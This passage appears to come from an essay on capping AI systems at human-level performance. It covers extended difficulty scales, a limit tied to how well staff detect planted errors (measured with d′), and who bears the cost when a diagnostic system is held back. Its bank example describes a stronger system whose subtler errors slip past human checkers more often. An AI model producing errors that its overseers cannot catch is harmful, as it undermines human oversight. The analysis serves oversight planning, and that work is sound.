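The worldwide scale of Romero and colleagues needs an anchor above human performance to rate tasks that nobody can do, because it defines difficulty by the share of people who succeed. With a base of 10 and about 8 billion people, a task that only one person can do is at level 9.9, and a task that nobody can do has no level.

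Jaffe and Sherburn use models as additional reference points. They compare each model with GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 or the experts, whichever is closest in release date. They then multiply the ratios to express every result relative to the experts. If a model is 1.5 times as efficient as a reference model, and that reference model is 1.4 times as efficient as the experts, the model is 2.1 times as efficient as the experts. An error in either ratio carries through to the result.

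The meaning of "twice the human level" also depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on these tasks has doubled about every 3 months. Their final scores relative to the experts, ignoring computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months. A developer would therefore reach the same nominal target at very different times on the two scales. The uneven profiles also cause difficulty, because a single scale of ability assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. Extended scales therefore seem more useful for tracking a system in one narrow skill than for setting a general limit.

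### Starting from the task or the checkers

A target can be based on what the task requires instead of on anyone's performance. If a lifeguard must reach a swimmer within 60 seconds, that requirement stays the same when a robot can do it in 20. Such a requirement has a clear purpose and doesn't change when people start using AI, but it has the same limits as other criterion-referenced standards. Many tasks have no point at which the result is good enough. A better diagnosis, for example, is nearly always worth having. Where a requirement does exist, it is usually a minimum, so meeting it is no reason for the developer to stop improving the system.

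People's ability to check a system's work sets an upper limit on the target. Suppose a bank's AI system gets 5% of the statements in its reports wrong, and junior staff catch 80% of these errors. Then 1% of all statements are errors that slip through. A stronger system might get only 2% wrong but make subtler mistakes, of which the staff catch 40%. Now 1.2% slip through, so the bank's clients are slightly worse off even though the system itself is more accurate.

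A developer can estimate these rates by planting errors in reports and asking the staff to find them. Staff who flag everything would catch every error, so the test should also count how often they reject true statements. Peh and colleagues combine the two using a standard measure from research on perception:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of true statements rejected)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who catches 80% of the errors and rejects 20% of the true statements has a d′ of 1.7. Someone who rejects both equally often has a d′ of zero. The developer could let the system improve until d′ or the rate of missed errors crosses a limit agreed in advance.

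This limit also rises as checkers get better tools. That is a good reason for a target to rise, unlike people pasting a stronger model's answers into the baseline. The limit can give false assurance if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Still, it is the best of these options when the concern is losing oversight. Freezing the baseline suits comparisons over time and simulations of a fixed group, such as pupils before they had chatbots.

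### Who bears the loss

A human-level limit has no effect on a skill where the system is still behind people, but it makes the system perform worse where it would otherwise be ahead. Suppose radiologists miss 10 of every 100 cancers and an unrestricted system would miss 6. If a developer holds the system at the radiologists' level, 4 more of every 100 patients with cancer go undiagnosed. Those patients didn't choose the target, and most will never know about it.

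Whether such a loss is real depends on why the developer set the limit. If the limit marks the point where a faulty reward stops tracking quality, training past it would raise the score without improving the diagnoses, so patients lose nothing. Nor does anyone lose when a system built to simulate a fifth-grader is kept at a fifth-grader's level. The conflict is serious when the system's extra ability is genuine and the limit exists so that people can check its work. Patients then give up better average results in return for protection against mistakes that nobody would notice. Because the same patients bear the loss and receive the protection, it is reasonable to ask them to agree to the limit. A limit that mainly protects the income of the radiologists in the reference group is harder to defend.

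The loss also grows as systems improve. If efficiency on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks kept doubling every three months, a limit at the experts' level would give up a factor of about nine in efficiency after half a year, up from 2.3 now. The system would still save money at today's limit, because the best model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs. If the limit made each run 2.3 times as expensive, the system would cost about a thirteenth as much as the experts.

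A developer that limits its system to human level also loses sales. If competitors set no limit, users may switch to their systems, and the limit won't protect those who leave. For people without access to a professional, even a system held at human level may be far better than the help they have now, so what matters most to them is whether the limit keeps the system cheap and available. A hospital choosing between a limited system and an unlimited one needs to know how many correct diagnoses it would miss because of the limit, so the developer should measure the unlimited system's real quality and publish the difference.
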